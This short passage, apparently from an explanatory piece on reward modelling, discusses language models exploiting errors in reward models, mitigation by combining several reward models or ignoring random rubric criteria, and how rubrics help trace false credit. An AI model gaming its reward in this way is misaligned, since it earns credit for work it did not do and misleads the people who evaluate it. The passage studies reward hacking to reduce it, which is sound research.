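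Researchers often combine several reward models so that a language model can't exploit the errors of just one. This reduces such exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Ignoring randomly chosen rubric criteria serves a similar purpose without training extra models.

None of these experiments trained one model on a rubric and another on human preferences for the same length of time, so they can't show which reward makes quality decline earlier or more steeply. Rubrics make the failure easier to diagnose, since Mahmoud and colleagues could trace each false credit to a particular criterion.
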